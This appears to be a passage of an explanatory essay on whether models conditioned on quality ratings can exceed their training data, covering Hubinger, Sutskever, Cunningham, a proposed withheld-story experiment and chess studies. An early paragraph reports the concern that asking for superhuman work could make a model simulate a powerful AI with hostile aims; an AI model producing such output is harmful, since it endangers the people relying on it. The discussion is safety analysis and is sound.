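On this view, "Rating: 10" makes the model predict who would have written a story with that label. If no living author could plausibly write a story that good, the model is more likely to produce a parody or an advertisement than a masterpiece. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a model restricted to predictions about the present won't show a superhuman ability, even if it has one, when nobody today could plausibly do the task at that level.

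The most probable source of exceptional work can also change over time. In 1990, they write, an exceptionally strong chess game would have come from exceptional human players, while in 2022 it would almost certainly have come from an AI system. They consider this dangerous for very capable models, because a request for work beyond any human's ability could lead the model to predict what a powerful AI with hostile aims would produce. Among other things, they suggest asking for less. The developer lists requests from most to least likely, measures the results in that order and stops when they no longer improve. They add that asking for too much will often still produce the model's best work, but with extra risk and no benefit. They think careful conditioning might produce work as good as that of any conceivable person or group, and that requests beyond that are unsafe.

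For the story model the risk is slight, but a developer could use the same procedure to decide how high a rating to request.

On a more pessimistic view, a predictor can at most imitate the best author it has seen. Training lowers the loss when the stories written for an 8 resemble the existing 8s, and improving on them doesn't lower it further. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, put a version of this to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, in March 2023. Sutskever disagreed, replying that a developer could ask what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and that a good enough network could probably extrapolate to such a person even if none exists. He offered no experimental evidence. His argument also depends on all four claims about the story model, with wisdom in place of the rating.

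Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also reject the idea that human data sets a ceiling in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler used Brahe's data to discover that the orbits are elliptical. A network would predict further entries in Brahe's tables better with Kepler's ellipses than with Brahe's own theory, so training it to imitate the records can reward knowledge that Brahe lacked.

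The example works because the planets determined the entries, not Brahe's opinions. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) shows how this affects the choice of prompt. A model that had found a better theory of the planets should still answer "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with the position people would give. If the prompt instead begins a report of where Venus "was observed to be" on that date, the model should complete it with the true position.

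A rating resembles the observation more than the question, because readers add it after the author has finished. It can therefore reflect knowledge that the author didn't have. Cunningham uses the term "tacit knowledge" for what people can use but can't state, and many readers can recognise an excellent story but can't write one. As a partial example, he cites a model trained on people's judgements of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he warns that the human writers may have had different goals. The model also learned from feedback on its own output, which conditional training does not provide. A heading such as "the best story ever written" is more like the question, since it usually reflects only what an author or publisher claims.

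Cunningham also distinguishes several ways a model could be "better than humans". It could make smaller errors than people do on average, than their averaged answer, or than the best single person. The hardest way is to beat the best person on each individual question. He thinks imitation can easily achieve the easier kinds by averaging out errors and combining expertise. A request for a 10 asks for the hardest kind, because no story in the collection, on any subject, is rated above 8. When he wrote, Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman performance of that kind, and he called the overall evidence unclear.

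### Predictions for each encoding

The table shows the average rating readers would give, assuming that quality and ability cause no problems and that a request for an 8 yields an 8. For the word tags, the developer uses "very good" for an 8, then requests "excellent" for a 9, "superb" for a 10 and "the greatest story ever written" for a 100. The prompt in the last row contains five stories rated between 3 and 8.

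| How the rating enters | Request for 9 | Request for 10 | Request for 100 | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no normalisation | About 9 | About 10 | Nearly the same text every time, good or bad | Only with agents: returns peaked near the best recording, then held or collapsed |
| Scalar, with normalisation | 8 to 9 | 8 to 10 | A fixed level, perhaps with the subject ignored | Only with agents: returns held but did not keep rising |
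| Digits in text | 8 to 9 | About 1 if the model uses the first of two digit tokens, otherwise 8 or more | As for 10 with single-digit tokens, otherwise unclear | Not with ratings; sums failed just past the trained length |
| Unused tag | About 5, perhaps erratic | The same | The same | Not with ratings; barely trained tokens gave odd output |
| Word tag | 8 or slightly more | 8 or slightly more | An advertisement or a joke | No |
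| Scored examples in the prompt | About as good as the best examples | The same or slightly worse | As for 10, or a joke | Only just above the best score, on settings for decision trees: the average fell |

The ranges for a normalised scalar depend on how soon the output levels off. In the earlier example with two entries, a request for 9 moves the output as far as 8.9 would if the response were linear, and a request for 10 moves it as far as 9.7 would. If the output already starts to level off within the training range, these equivalent values are closer to 8.

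A score of 9 exceeds the best score among the examples by a fifth of the observed spread, and a score of 100 exceeds it by more than 18 times the spread, so the LLAMBO result provides little evidence about any of the three requests.

No single request distinguishes all the encodings. If the model reads the score as digits and relies on the first one, its stories would be fine at 9 and terrible at 10, which would distinguish digits from scalars. An unused tag would give much the same result at 9, 10 and 100. Scalar inputs with and without normalisation might give similar results at 9 and 10, so the developer would need the request for 100 to tell them apart.

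The agent results are the only direct measurements in the first two rows, and they are less favourable than the predictions. An agent may have lacked the skill to exceed the reward in its best recording, or its actions may have led to unfamiliar situations in which it then acted badly. Either problem would break the assumptions behind the table, so these tests can't show whether a scalar input would improve stories.

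### Withholding the best stories

To test the predictions, a developer needs a collection that does contain 9s and 10s, and then keeps them out of training. The steps are:

1. Set aside every story rated above 8 and train one model for each encoding on the rest.
2. Request stories at 8, 9, 10 and 100 on the same subjects as the withheld stories.
3. Mix the generated stories with the withheld ones and with real 8s, and remove the labels.
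4. Have a new panel of readers rate them all without knowing who wrote a story or which rating the developer requested.

The panel has to score the withheld stories again because some got their original rating by luck. If errors are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, stories originally rated 10 would average only 7.5 with new readers. A generated story should have to match that average rather than the original rating.

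If the panel's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across stories, the developer needs about 140 stories per request for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point at the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing four requests under each of six encodings would take about 3,400 generated stories.

A second model, trained on the whole collection, shows what the network can do when it has seen 9s and 10s. If this model can't write anything better than an 8, the restricted model's failure is no evidence about how it handles unseen labels. If the second model writes good 9s and the restricted model doesn't, the developer can measure length, subject and other features to see whether the restricted model continued the wrong trend or stopped responding to the label.

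The collection should also be newer than the pretraining text. Otherwise, that text may include the withheld stories, perhaps with their ratings.

Two chess projects contain parts of this design. In chess, a model's strength can be measured by playing games, without a panel of readers. *Transcendence* (2024) took about a billion games from the website Lichess, removed those by players above a chosen rating, and trained a language model to predict the moves in the rest. The model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. Abreu and colleagues report that a model trained on players rated 1,000 reached a rating of 1,500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1,500 would score about 95% of the points against one rated 1,000.

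This result is good evidence that a model can outperform the people who supplied its training data. The gain came from sampling at a low temperature, which removes errors that different players make independently. The model never received a rating as input, so the result doesn't test whether asking for a higher one helps.

The other project, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), does give its network a rating as input. It trained a single network on 256 million positions from games by players rated between 400 and 2,899. The researchers wrote each player's rating into parts of the board description that would otherwise be empty, so the network can imitate any level in that range.

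Someone could retrain this network on players rated up to 1,500, then have it play at settings of 1,600, 1,700 and 2,500. The original network, which trained on stronger players, would show what each setting should produce. Lack of ability would be less of an obstacle here than for the story model, because the researchers started from the weights of Leela, a chess program far stronger than any human, though further training might have erased some of that strength. If the retrained network played better at 1,700 than at 1,500, it could be continuing the trend in its training games or using skill retained from Leela. Repeating the test with a network that starts from random weights would distinguish between these explanations.
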